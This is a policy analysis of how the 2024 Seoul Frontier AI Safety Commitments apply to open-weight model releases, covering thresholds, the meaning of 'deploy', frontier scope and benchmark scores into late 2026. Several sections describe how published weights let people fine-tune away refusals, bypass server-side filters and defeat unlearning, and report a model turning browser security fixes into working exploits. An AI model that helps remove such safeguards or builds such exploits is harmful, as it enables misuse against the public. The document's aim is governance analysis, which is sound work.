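# How the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments apply to open-weight release

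## What did companies promise in Seoul in May 2024?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about severe risks from advanced AI. Sixteen AI companies and research institutes agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, and four more companies had joined by February 2025. Each signatory promised to decide in advance what level of risk from its models would be intolerable, to publish a document explaining how it would stay below that level, and, in the extreme case, to hold a model back altogether. Some signatories only sell access to models that run on servers they control. Others, including Meta and Mistral AI, also publish models as files that anyone can download, alter and run. A company that does this gives up most of its later control over the model, so exactly what it promised beforehand matters a good deal.

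### The summit and the signatories

The United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. At a British summit at Bletchley Park six months earlier, 28 governments had signed a non-binding declaration on AI risk, and several companies had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a state testing body, examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four major developers involved had not yet given the institute that access.

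The two host governments announced the companies' pledge in Seoul on the day President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a virtual session of world leaders. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the sixteen original signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu AI (China).

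Zhipu was the only Chinese company on that list, a gap that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called conspicuous given the broad support from leading Western developers. On 7 February 2025, MLex (2025) reported, the British government added the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI and two American companies, the chip designer NVIDIA and the coding start-up Magic. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) showed no further additions as of June 2026, so the total was still twenty.

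### The eight paragraphs

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a plain-text copy of the pledge in a database of AI policy documents, has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. It covers only "frontier AI", which roughly means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

In Paragraph I, signatories promise to assess a model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable use and misuse. They should also consider results from outside testers and governments, as appropriate.

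Most of the other commitments depend on the threshold introduced in Paragraph II, which is the level at which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each company promised to set its own threshold, explain how it arrived at it, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models are to it. A company may define the threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of deployment, so long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. Companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but each company makes the decision itself.

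Companies have set different thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Magic's threshold if a non-expert could use it to synthesize a viable pandemic agent, or an expert could use it to synthesize a new biological threat. A model that helped a novice make a known chemical weapon would therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Magic's. Three of the twelve frameworks, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, had no such capability thresholds.

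In May 2024, Maria Koskinen of Saidot, a company that sells AI governance software, told a trade reporter (the article is available on Nordot) that thresholds companies choose for themselves may work less well than thresholds set at a higher level. Koskinen contrasted them with the EU AI Act, in which legislators define "systemic risk". On the summit's second day, 27 nations and the EU declared an ambition to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals to follow before the next summit in France, according to the law firm Freshfields. Company frameworks still varied in how they defined thresholds and risk tiers when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) surveyed them for the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that more than thirty countries and international organisations helped guide.

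In paragraph III the signatories promise to explain how they will choose and apply mitigations, the measures that keep risk within the thresholds. The two examples are changes to a system's behaviour and strong security for "unreleased model weights". Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model. The commitments don't mention publishing weights deliberately. Their only other reference to weights is in the preamble, where companies affirm that they will invest in protecting proprietary and unreleased weights.

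Paragraph IV contains the promise that made headlines. If tests show that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the company might train the model to refuse such requests, filter out suspicious prompts, and ban accounts that keep trying. Some misuse will still get through, and the risk that remains after all the safeguards is called the residual risk. The company may develop the model further or deploy it only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can reduce the risk enough, the company has committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Whether "deploy" includes publishing weights is a separate question. The company decides both where the threshold lies and whether the model falls below it, and paragraph IV does not require anyone outside the company to confirm either judgement.

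Companies promised to keep investing in risk assessment and mitigation (paragraph V) and to have internal governance with clear roles and enough resources to carry out the other commitments (paragraph VI).

Outsiders depend mostly on paragraph VII, in which signatories promise public transparency about how they implement paragraphs I to VI. This requires more than publishing a framework, because it also covers what a company did about a given model. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. It should still share the details with trusted actors such as its home government. But the company itself decides whether an exception applies, and a reader who finds no test results for a model has no sure way to tell whether the company had a valid reason to withhold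 them or broke its promise.

Under paragraph VIII, companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework. A company that involves none of them can meet this commitment by saying so.

### The Paris deadline

To show how they were meeting the Commitments, signatories promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The four late signatories joined three days before it opened. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories.

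A company can also change its framework after publishing it. Under the preamble, a company's approach to any of the eight paragraphs "may evolve" because the science is still developing. The company must then give its reasons in a public update, but it needs nobody's consent. A signatory that raises a threshold, or drops a safeguard it described a year earlier, can remain within the pledge if it says openly what it changed and why.

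The political mood had shifted by the deadline. Wilhelm (2025), in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, observes that the rhetoric in Paris emphasised AI's benefits over its risks, and therefore treats the pledge's future as an open question.

### A pledge without an enforcer

The Commitments are not law, and no body checks compliance or penalises breaches. In the British press release announcing them, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the "voluntary commitment" and added that regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, called it a foundation for domestic regulation. In January 2025 British ministers told Parliament that they planned binding requirements for the few companies developing the most powerful models, building on the voluntary commitments from Seoul and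 Bletchley (UK Parliament, 2025).

The UK government relied on persuasion. In July 2025, a member of parliament asked what it was doing to make signatories keep their commitments. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected them to do so and that the AI Security Institute (the renamed testing body) was in discussion with all major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

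The following month, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Commitments by releasing its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*). A company spokesperson told TIME that Google DeepMind was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the model had gone through rigorous checks. The dispute remained unresolved because no one had the authority to rule on it. Public embarrassment does put pressure on a large company, but only if outsiders can see enough to make an accusation.

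### Weights and open-weight release

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that a computer repeatedly adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. They represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, and together they largely determine how the model responds to a given input. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model on suitable hardware without paying for the training.

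Most people use AI through an app, or through software that sends requests to a programming interface (an API), while the model and its weights stay on servers the developer controls. Some developers also let customers retrain a model through an API without sharing the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online for download. People often call such models "open source", but the training code and data usually stay private, and the licence may include restrictions, as with Meta's Llama models.

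The difference matters for safety because nobody can recall published weights. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which will stop many casual misusers, but copies survive on private machines and people can upload them elsewhere. The developer also cannot fix a flaw for everyone. When a company runs a model on its own servers, a single fix reaches every user, but people who downloaded the weights can keep running the old version indefinitely.

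Many safeguards, such as prompt filters, output filters, usage monitoring and account bans, also depend on requests passing through the company's servers. Someone who runs the model on their own computer bypasses them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, acknowledges that developers who build on them will in some contexts have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's products. Malicious users have no reason to do so, though well-meaning businesses may.

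The model's training to refuse harmful requests remains after release, but others can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to legal drafting, but it can also remove the model's refusals or make it better at a harmful task. OpenAI says that determined attackers could retrain its released models for harm, and that it would be unable to add mitigations or revoke access. Researchers are working on models that resist such tampering. In one result that Bengio and colleagues cite, removing harmful material from the training data was ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also weaken some useful abilities. How well any of these methods work against real attackers is still uncertain.

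This changes how a company estimates residual risk under paragraph IV. If the model runs on its own servers, the company can count its filters and account bans, and can tighten them later if the estimate turns out too low. If it publishes the weights, it can count only safeguards that withstand attempts to remove them, and it has to get the estimate right before release. This also explains why the Commitments pay attention to theft, since a thief who copies secret weights can do with them what anyone can do with published ones.

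Advocates of open release claim considerable benefits. Researchers and small companies that cannot afford to train a leading model can study one and build on it, for instance by adapting it to a language that large developers neglect. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and more people can look for flaws. Two signatories emphasized their openness in the press release announcing the pledge. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called "democratizing access" essential to innovation, and Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute said the institute was committed to open-sourcing its language models.

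## Does a promise not to deploy cover publishing a model's weights?

The promise probably covers publishing weights, although a signatory could argue otherwise. In paragraph IV, companies promise not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. The Commitments define "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy", and they don't mention open release. "Deploy" could mean making a model available to others in any way, including by publishing its weights, or it could mean only running the model as a service. On the narrower reading, a company could find a model too dangerous to offer through its own app, publish the weights instead, and still keep its promise.

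### How "deploy" fits the rest of the text

That result fits poorly with the other paragraphs. The thresholds in paragraph II apply to "severe risks posed by a model or system", however the model reaches the public. A company that took the narrow reading would still have to set a threshold, check whether its model had crossed it, and explain how it would keep the risk down. It is hard to see why anyone would draft a pledge that required these steps but did not require the company to act on the results before publishing the weights.

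The duty in paragraph I to consider a model's context and its "foreseeable use and misuse" also supports the view that the promise covers publishing weights. A company that publishes weights can easily foresee that somebody will remove the model's refusals, since researchers have shown many times how to do it. Companies also promise in paragraph I to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", which surely includes publication, so the duty applies even if the paragraph's requirement of an assessment "before deploying" is read narrowly to exclude models a company only publishes.

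The phrase "model or system" slightly supports the broad reading. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to company safety policies issued just before the Bletchley summit, describes a deployed AI system as typically combining a core model with other components, such as moderation filters and a user interface. A company running a chatbot deploys a system in this sense. The Commitments also cover deploying a model, and publishing weights is the clearest example of releasing a model on its own. This isn't conclusive, because engineers also talk of deploying a model through an API.

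Paragraph IV narrows the loophole because companies also promise not to *develop* a model whose risks they cannot mitigate. A model whose risks are intolerable even on a secure server should therefore never reach release. The loophole still matters for models whose risks are tolerable while the company controls them but become intolerable once anyone can alter them.

### "Unreleased model weights"

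The best textual argument for the narrow reading is that the Commitments mention only "unreleased" weights, and only as something to keep secure. That wording evidently reflects an awareness that companies publish some weights, yet the Commitments put no condition on publishing them. This was the obvious place to restrict open release, if that had been the intention.

The history of the phrase weakens that argument. It comes from promises companies made to the White House in 2023. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the July fact sheet, in which seven companies, including Meta, agreed to invest in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The preamble to the Seoul text repeats the wording exactly. Eight more companies, including Cohere and IBM, made the same promise that September, according to the White House's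 *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Cohere, IBM and the seven July companies were all original Seoul signatories, so nine of the sixteen had already accepted the phrase.

Under the 2023 White House commitments, companies were to protect unreleased weights from theft. They were to treat the weights as "core intellectual property", limit access to staff whose jobs required it, and run a programme to detect insider threats, as JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* summarises. This duty of secrecy covers only "unreleased" weights, since a company can't protect a file from theft after making it available to everyone. What a company must do before it publishes weights is a separate question.

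In the White House fact sheets, the companies agreed that weights should be "released only when intended and when security risks are considered". So the American government accepted release as a legitimate choice, provided that security risks were considered. The Seoul text includes the phrase about unreleased weights but omits this condition. Perhaps the drafters dropped it to keep the support of open-weight developers, or perhaps they thought it redundant, since paragraphs I to IV require far more than considering the risks.

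In any case, the argument doesn't establish the narrow reading, because release can be a normal option and still have limits. Offering a model through an API is also a normal option, and everyone agrees that paragraph IV limits it. On the day of the announcement, the Technology Innovation Institute said it was committed to open-sourcing its models. That statement is also consistent with the broad reading, as long as none of those models crosses the institute's threshold.

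### Who deploys an open model?

The other argument for the narrow reading is that people in the industry often say a developer *releases* an open model and whoever downloads it *deploys* it. In the UK government's announcement of the pledge, Nick Clegg of Meta mentioned safety tools that Meta had published so that developers using Llama 3 could "deploy them safely". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes a tiered approach to open-weight release, likewise says that people can download advanced open-weight models and deploy them anywhere. If the downloader is the one who deploys, Meta's promise not to deploy a dangerous model would not stop Meta from publishing it.

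But even if a downloader deploys a model, the developer that published its weights may have deployed it too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployment" in both senses. It refers to "downstream deployers" and also describes deployment options that range from closed API access to fully open weights. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, which signed the Commitments as Zhipu. So at least one signatory now treats publishing weights as a form of deployment. However, the framework dates from November 2026, so it is weak evidence of what sixteen companies meant in May 2024.

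### What officials said in 2023 and 2024

British official usage is earlier and clearer. *Emerging processes*, which the UK government published seven months before the Seoul summit, lists the stages of development and deployment at which a company might need mitigations. The list includes "Irreversible deployment, for example, open-sourcing of models", after internal use, public release through an API and the addition of tools. The guide also presents an API and open-sourcing as two options for a company deciding "whether and how to deploy a model". Its advice to consider the risks of open-sourcing appears under the heading about preparing to pause development or deployment. It explains risk thresholds in terms of the risk that would be unacceptable "for a model release to create".

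This guide deserves more weight than most background documents because the Commitments resemble it so closely. The two define frontier AI in almost the same words; the main difference is that the Commitments add "or systems" after "models". Both also move from risk assessment to thresholds, then to mitigations and an assessment of the residual risk, and then to stopping if the mitigations fall short. The government that published the guide later co-hosted the summit and announced the Commitments, so it seems unlikely that they dropped the widest meaning of "deploy".

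Still, the guide is not an official interpretation of the pledge. The government presented it as a menu of possible practices, not as policy, and the companies signed a different document, which South Korea also sponsored. The guide also noted that open models have significant benefits for researchers, including safety researchers, and that these might sometimes outweigh the risks. Paragraph IV of the pledge contains no exception for benefits.

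The closest thing to an official interpretation came the day after the announcement, in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In it, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, described the companies' task as establishing "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". "Release" fits the publication of weights better than "deploy" does, and a limit on releasing models would naturally include releasing them openly. But Donelan was summarising two days of talks for the press, did not mention weights, and was probably not choosing between technical terms. *Emerging processes* also uses "release" for API access, in the phrase "public release via API".

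That day 27 countries and the EU also issued a ministerial statement listing factors for assessing the risks of frontier models. Computer Weekly reported that the factors include foreseeable misuse, deployment contexts, "reach" and how well safeguards withstand malicious attacks. An open release affects all of these. But the companies did not sign the statement, and the list is optional even for governments.

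No public statement by a drafter, official or signatory appears to settle whether the promise not to deploy a model covers publishing its weights. The press release announcing the pledge quotes 25 ministers, executives and researchers, and none of them says whether it does. The UK government's page for the Commitments lists no changes since publication except the addition of later signatories.

The chief executive of Meta, a leading open developer, accepted in principle that safety might rule out publishing a model. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) quotes him as saying that if a model's capabilities changed qualitatively and "it's not responsible to open source it, then we won't". According to the paper, Meta had not explained how it would decide. His remark is also not an interpretation of the Commitments.

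The meaning of "deploy" came into public dispute in 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report and without publishing its weights. TIME reported that a senior director called the launch "experimental" and said the report would come with the production version. By then Google had opened the model to all its free users. An open letter from lawmakers, reproduced in full in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), asked the company to adopt a definition under which "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed". Weights on a public download site would easily meet that definition. Google's public reply did not include a definition of its own. Since a signatory can contest the word for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, another could also contest it for downloadable weights.

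### Can a company keep paragraph V after publishing?

The broad reading has an awkward consequence under paragraph V, where companies promise continued investment. That investment should include processes to monitor whether mitigations are adequate and to identify additional ones "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". This work is routine for a hosted model.

With published weights most of it is impossible, because the developer can neither watch how people use the model nor fix every copy. Tse and colleagues suggest some substitutes for direct monitoring:

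- watching how people abuse comparable models that run behind an API
- tracking altered versions that people upload to public sites
- sharing early warnings with other developers.

They say these do not close the gap, and that mitigation has to shift to the wider ecosystem if a published model later turns out to be intolerably dangerous.

The wording of paragraph V is too weak to require, by itself, a stricter test before release. One could argue that it does, because a company that must keep risks below the threshold and cannot add safeguards later needs to be sure before publishing that the risks will stay there. But companies promise only to have processes for monitoring mitigations and identifying new ones, not to be able to apply each new mitigation to every copy of a model. A company could study how people attack its published model, use the lessons in the next one, and plausibly claim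 to have kept paragraph V, even though the first model stayed as dangerous as before.

This looks like a drafting gap. Paragraph V seems to have been written with hosted models in mind. *Emerging processes* had already distinguished reversible from irreversible deployment and recommended trying the reversible kind first, but the Seoul text includes none of that advice.

Paragraph IV largely fills the gap, provided that publishing weights counts as deploying. The company may go ahead only if it assesses that residual risks "would stay below the thresholds". The word "stay" makes this assessment a forecast. Nobody can undo the publication of weights, so the company cannot count on later fixes, and the same promise requires a larger margin of safety at the start.

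### What the broad reading requires

The broad reading, in which "deploy" includes publishing weights, is clearly stronger. It fits the thresholds and the duty to consider foreseeable misuse, it matches how the British government used "deploy" shortly before the summit, and it doesn't allow a company to publish a model that it may not host. The narrow reading relies on a phrase about theft and on the use of "deploy" for what a downloader does, but the word can apply to the publisher at the same time. A court might want more evidence than this before penalising anyone, but no court enforces the commitments.

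Before publishing weights, a signatory should therefore assess what the most capable likely misuser could get the model to do, including by modifying it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to the model developer's. Assessing only what ordinary users can do is not enough, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download.

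The company also has to discount safeguards that will not last, and these include more than trained refusals. Tse and colleagues report that methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. They think a developer needs to do worst-case fine-tuning before open release, which means retraining its own model to find out how much harm it could do. The Commitments do not name this test, but in paragraph V companies promise to take account of emerging best practice and science, so a signatory that skips the test should have a good reason.

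A model's risk may stay below the threshold when the company hosts it but exceed the threshold once people can download the weights. Suppose a model gives novices substantial help with a pathogen once someone removes its refusals, but the company's filters reliably block such requests on its own servers. The company may offer the model through an API, but it should not release the weights. The promise not to deploy "at all" applies only if no form of access would keep the risk below the threshold. Intermediate options include giving access only to vetted researchers, or offering the model through an API for a period before releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI took roughly this staged approach with its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, first having vetted security partners test it, then opening broader and API access, and finally publishing the full weights.

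None of this obliges a company to set a lower threshold for open models, which Tse and colleagues recommend. If a company defines its threshold by risk, though, an open model will reach it at a lower level of capability, because more people can misuse the model and fewer safeguards survive. If the threshold is defined by capability alone, the model reaches it at the same point whether or not the company publishes the weights. The outcome then depends on whether the mitigations are adequate for weights that anyone can alter.

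## Which open models are capable enough for the pledge to apply?

By late 2026, probably no open model published by a signatory is capable enough, on what seems the most natural reading of the definition. The Commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which AGORA's copy defines as highly capable general-purpose AI that can do many kinds of work and that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models. Companies have not promised to assess weaker models, set thresholds for them or withhold them.

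The definition compares a model with its rivals and sets no fixed level of capability. A model can therefore drop out of scope when other companies release something better, even though its weights haven't changed. The harm that someone could do with it does not fall. Risk thresholds don't necessarily move either. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk, for example, measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021. A model that crosses such a threshold this year will still cross it in two years, but the promise not to deploy it may have lapsed by then.

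Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a model's rank can change. In early September 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 60 on its Intelligence Index, one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* (a comparison of open-weight models) listed GLM-5.3 at 32, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. In between, stronger models had come out and Artificial Analysis had replaced several of its tests with harder ones.

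### Level with the best, or the best a developer has?

On a strict reading, only models roughly as capable as the best in the world are frontier AI. A looser reading covers each developer's most capable models, wherever they rank. The wording favours the strict reading, since the comparison is with "the most advanced models" rather than the developer's own.

The list of signatories is the main reason to consider the loose reading. IBM and Naver were not competing for the top of the rankings in May 2024, yet they undertook to develop and deploy "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly and to publish a framework within nine months. On the strict reading, they promised a framework for models they didn't have. A company can reasonably sign for models it hopes to build, but on that reading the pledge would have very little effect at several signatories.

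Version 1.1 of Meta's framework (Meta, 2025) combines the two readings. It covers "our forthcoming most advanced models and systems" that also match or exceed the most advanced models in the world. Taken literally, this excludes a Meta flagship that trails its rivals, even if Meta plans to publish the weights. Meta might still assess such a model under other parts of its AI governance, but its Seoul pledge would not require it to.

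One could also fix the comparison at May 2024, so that any model as good as the best of that month would stay in scope permanently. But the definition contains no date, and this reading would soon cover models that run on a laptop. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, can run in compressed form on a high-end MacBook. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), it scored 21 points above Llama 4 Maverick, the open model Meta released 16 months earlier.

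### The scores in November 2026

The Intelligence Index is a reasonable way to apply the definition of frontier AI because it measures general capability. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October, combines nine evaluations and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. It does not test for dangerous capabilities such as help with making a pathogen, so a score can help determine whether a model is frontier AI but is weak evidence of whether it is safe to publish.

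| Model | Developer | Signatory? | Open weights? | Score | Points behind Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Yes | No | 65 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | No | Yes | 46 | 19 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | Yes | No | 44 | 21 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | Yes | Yes | 32 | 33 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | 26 | 39 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | 14 | 51 |
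| Muse Glimmer | Meta | Yes | Yes | 6 | 59 |

The definition does not specify how close a model must come to "match" the best. When version 5 came out, the top three models scored 58, 57 and 55, which most people would call level. But even a margin of ten points below Fable 5.2 would exclude every open-weight model. A margin of 19 points would include Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, never signed the Commitments. GLM-5.3 would qualify only if a signatory accepted that a model with half the leader's score matches it.

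On a strict reading of the definition, no signatory's open-weight model was in scope in November 2026. The pledge also wouldn't apply to Muse Wonder, a closed model that Meta had introduced the month before as one of its most capable.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to classify because its results are uneven. In October it scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding and command-line use. That was the highest result Artificial Analysis had measured for any model, open or closed. But it scored only 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of hard knowledge and reasoning questions on which the leader scored 68%. It is unclear whether a model that leads in one capability would "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The definition's reference to "a wide variety of tasks" suggests that overall ability counts. However, misuse often depends on a single skill, and it would be strange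 to exempt a model that led the world in finding software flaws because it failed at physics. The question would matter a great deal if a signatory published a model with a similar profile.

The loose reading would cover GLM-5.3 and probably Mistral Large 4, because each is its developer's highest-scoring model on the November list. But this reading has odd results too, since it would exclude Claude Haiku 5.5, which is stronger than GLM-5.3, because Anthropic has better models. Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 36 in October, more than any model whose weights were then available.

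The loose reading also treats nearly equal models from the same company differently. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* uses a separate scale, the Progress Index, designed to track capability over time. GLM-5.3 scores 323 on it, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash scores 319 at about a ninth of the cost per task. If only the top model counts, Z.AI could publish GLM-5.3-Flash without any assessment under the pledge. Reading "most capable models" to include near-equals would avoid this.

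### How far open models trail closed ones

The strict reading gave a less obvious answer earlier in 2026. In April, the two best open-weight models scored 54, against 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57 for the leading models from Google and Anthropic, according to *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. But in August, the firm's *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) listed Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 among the "current frontier models", with a score of 57, four points behind the leader.

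Part of the later gap comes from the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis moved its index to version 5, the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The company had dropped three evaluations, added two and upgraded three more, so 60% of the index now uses private questions or held-out answers. Under a definition based on rank, a developer's obligations could change because a benchmarking company revised its tests, which would be odd.

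Open models generally seem to do worse against closed models when the test questions are private. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put them roughly 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which may explain some of the difference. If so, public scores make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

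Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index, finds a shorter lag, with the best open-weight models trailing closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap is 8 index points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months and the gap at about 7 points, so there is little sign that open models are catching up.

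On the strict reading, a lag of a few months is enough to take open models out of scope, which should worry people because the lag is so short. Suppose a company hosts a model in January that matches the best in the world. The company has to assess it before deployment, and it can add filters afterwards. By May somebody can publish weights with much the same abilities, which nobody can recall, and the strict reading requires no assessment because the leading models have improved. A signatory could even use the delay deliberately, by keeping a model on its own servers until competitors overtake it and then publishing the weights. If the company had already found the model's risks intolerable when it was at the frontier, publishing it later would defeat the purpose of the promise, though perhaps not violate its wording.

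### Gemma, Phi, Granite and other smaller models

Many of the open models that signatories publish are far below the frontier, including Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi, IBM's Granite, NVIDIA's Nemotron, Cohere's Command models and now Meta's Muse Glimmer. On the strict reading, the pledge clearly does not apply to any of these. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Gemma 4 31B at 30 and Muse Glimmer at 35, while Meta's own hosted model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 57. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* page lists the small model at 6 on the harder November index, below the median of 12 for open models of similar size.

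Under the loose reading, the pledge would not cover Gemma or Muse Glimmer, which are secondary products for companies with much stronger hosted models. Granite, Nemotron and Command are their developers' main model families, so the pledge would cover the largest model in each, even if it was less capable than a model that Google or Meta could leave out. IBM would then have more to do under the pledge than Google for an equally capable model.

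As written, Meta's 2025 framework does not cover Muse Glimmer. When the model was released, it was not among Meta's most advanced and was well short of other developers' best models, so it met neither part of the scope clause. That version of the framework therefore did not require Meta to test whether Muse Glimmer could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack.

The Commitments do not require a company to announce that it considers a model out of scope. The natural place to say so is the model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. If the company reports tests under its framework there, it hardly matters whether the model is in scope. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models in 2025, although it had more capable models at the time. If a company instead says that a model is out of scope and explains why, outsiders can at least check that claim against public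 benchmarks. If it does neither, readers cannot tell whether it judged the model too weak to be covered or never considered the question.

### Is it safe to exempt weaker models?

There is a good case for leaving most small models alone. Muse Glimmer scored 953 on a test of realistic office work on which the human baseline is 1,000. When it did not know the answer to a factual question, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining, at a rate of 82%. A would-be attacker who relied on such a model for chemistry would often be misled, and could download a stronger one anyway. (Whether that last point should excuse a release is a separate dispute.)

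The usual benefits of open release are easiest to get from small models, because they need little hardware. Muse Glimmer, for example, fits on a single graphics processor. Meta argues that publishing weights also lets outsiders assess a model's capabilities independently and improves the science of evaluation. If every open release of a small model needed a full risk assessment, some would probably not happen.

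Expense is a valid objection mainly to the more elaborate tests. Meta's framework mentions red teaming, in which people try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. Both can require outside experts and take a long time. Automated tests cost much less. Artificial Analysis spends an average of $0.21 per task to run Muse Glimmer through its general index, against about $10 for Claude Opus 5.5. An automated screen for dangerous capabilities would need different questions, but running a small model through it would be similarly cheap.

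Distillation weakens the assumption that small models are harmless. A developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on some of the stronger model's skill at a fraction of the cost. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on outputs from Muse Spark, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5.

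A distilled model could inherit a dangerous skill from a frontier model and still score too low overall to count as frontier AI. Distillation is therefore a reason to check a small model for dangerous skills, but not to presume it has them, because the developer can leave hazardous outputs out of the training data. Nothing suggests that Muse Glimmer inherited such a skill.

Models also need fewer parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) than before to reach a given capability. Muse Glimmer roughly equalled Kimi K2.5, an earlier open model with 33 times as many parameters, on the index used in August. The same month, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored within a point of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. Small models compare less well with large ones on the newer, harder tests. In November, Qwen scored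 20 and GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored 32. Even so, a capability that requires a data centre one year may run not long afterwards on a desktop computer, which far more people own.

The most serious objection to a test based on rank is that the harm a model can do does not depend on its rank. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that in October 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at a cost on the order of $1,000. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. GLM-5.3 was well behind the leading models by then. Giving defenders stronger models does not help much here, because the attacker exploits the delay before users receive an update.

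The result shows that a model can be well outside the strict definition and still be capable enough to need testing. It does not show that GLM-5.3 should have stayed unpublished. The task was easier than the one in Meta's framework, where a model finds and exploits unknown flaws before defenders can patch them, because a published fix reveals where the flaw is.

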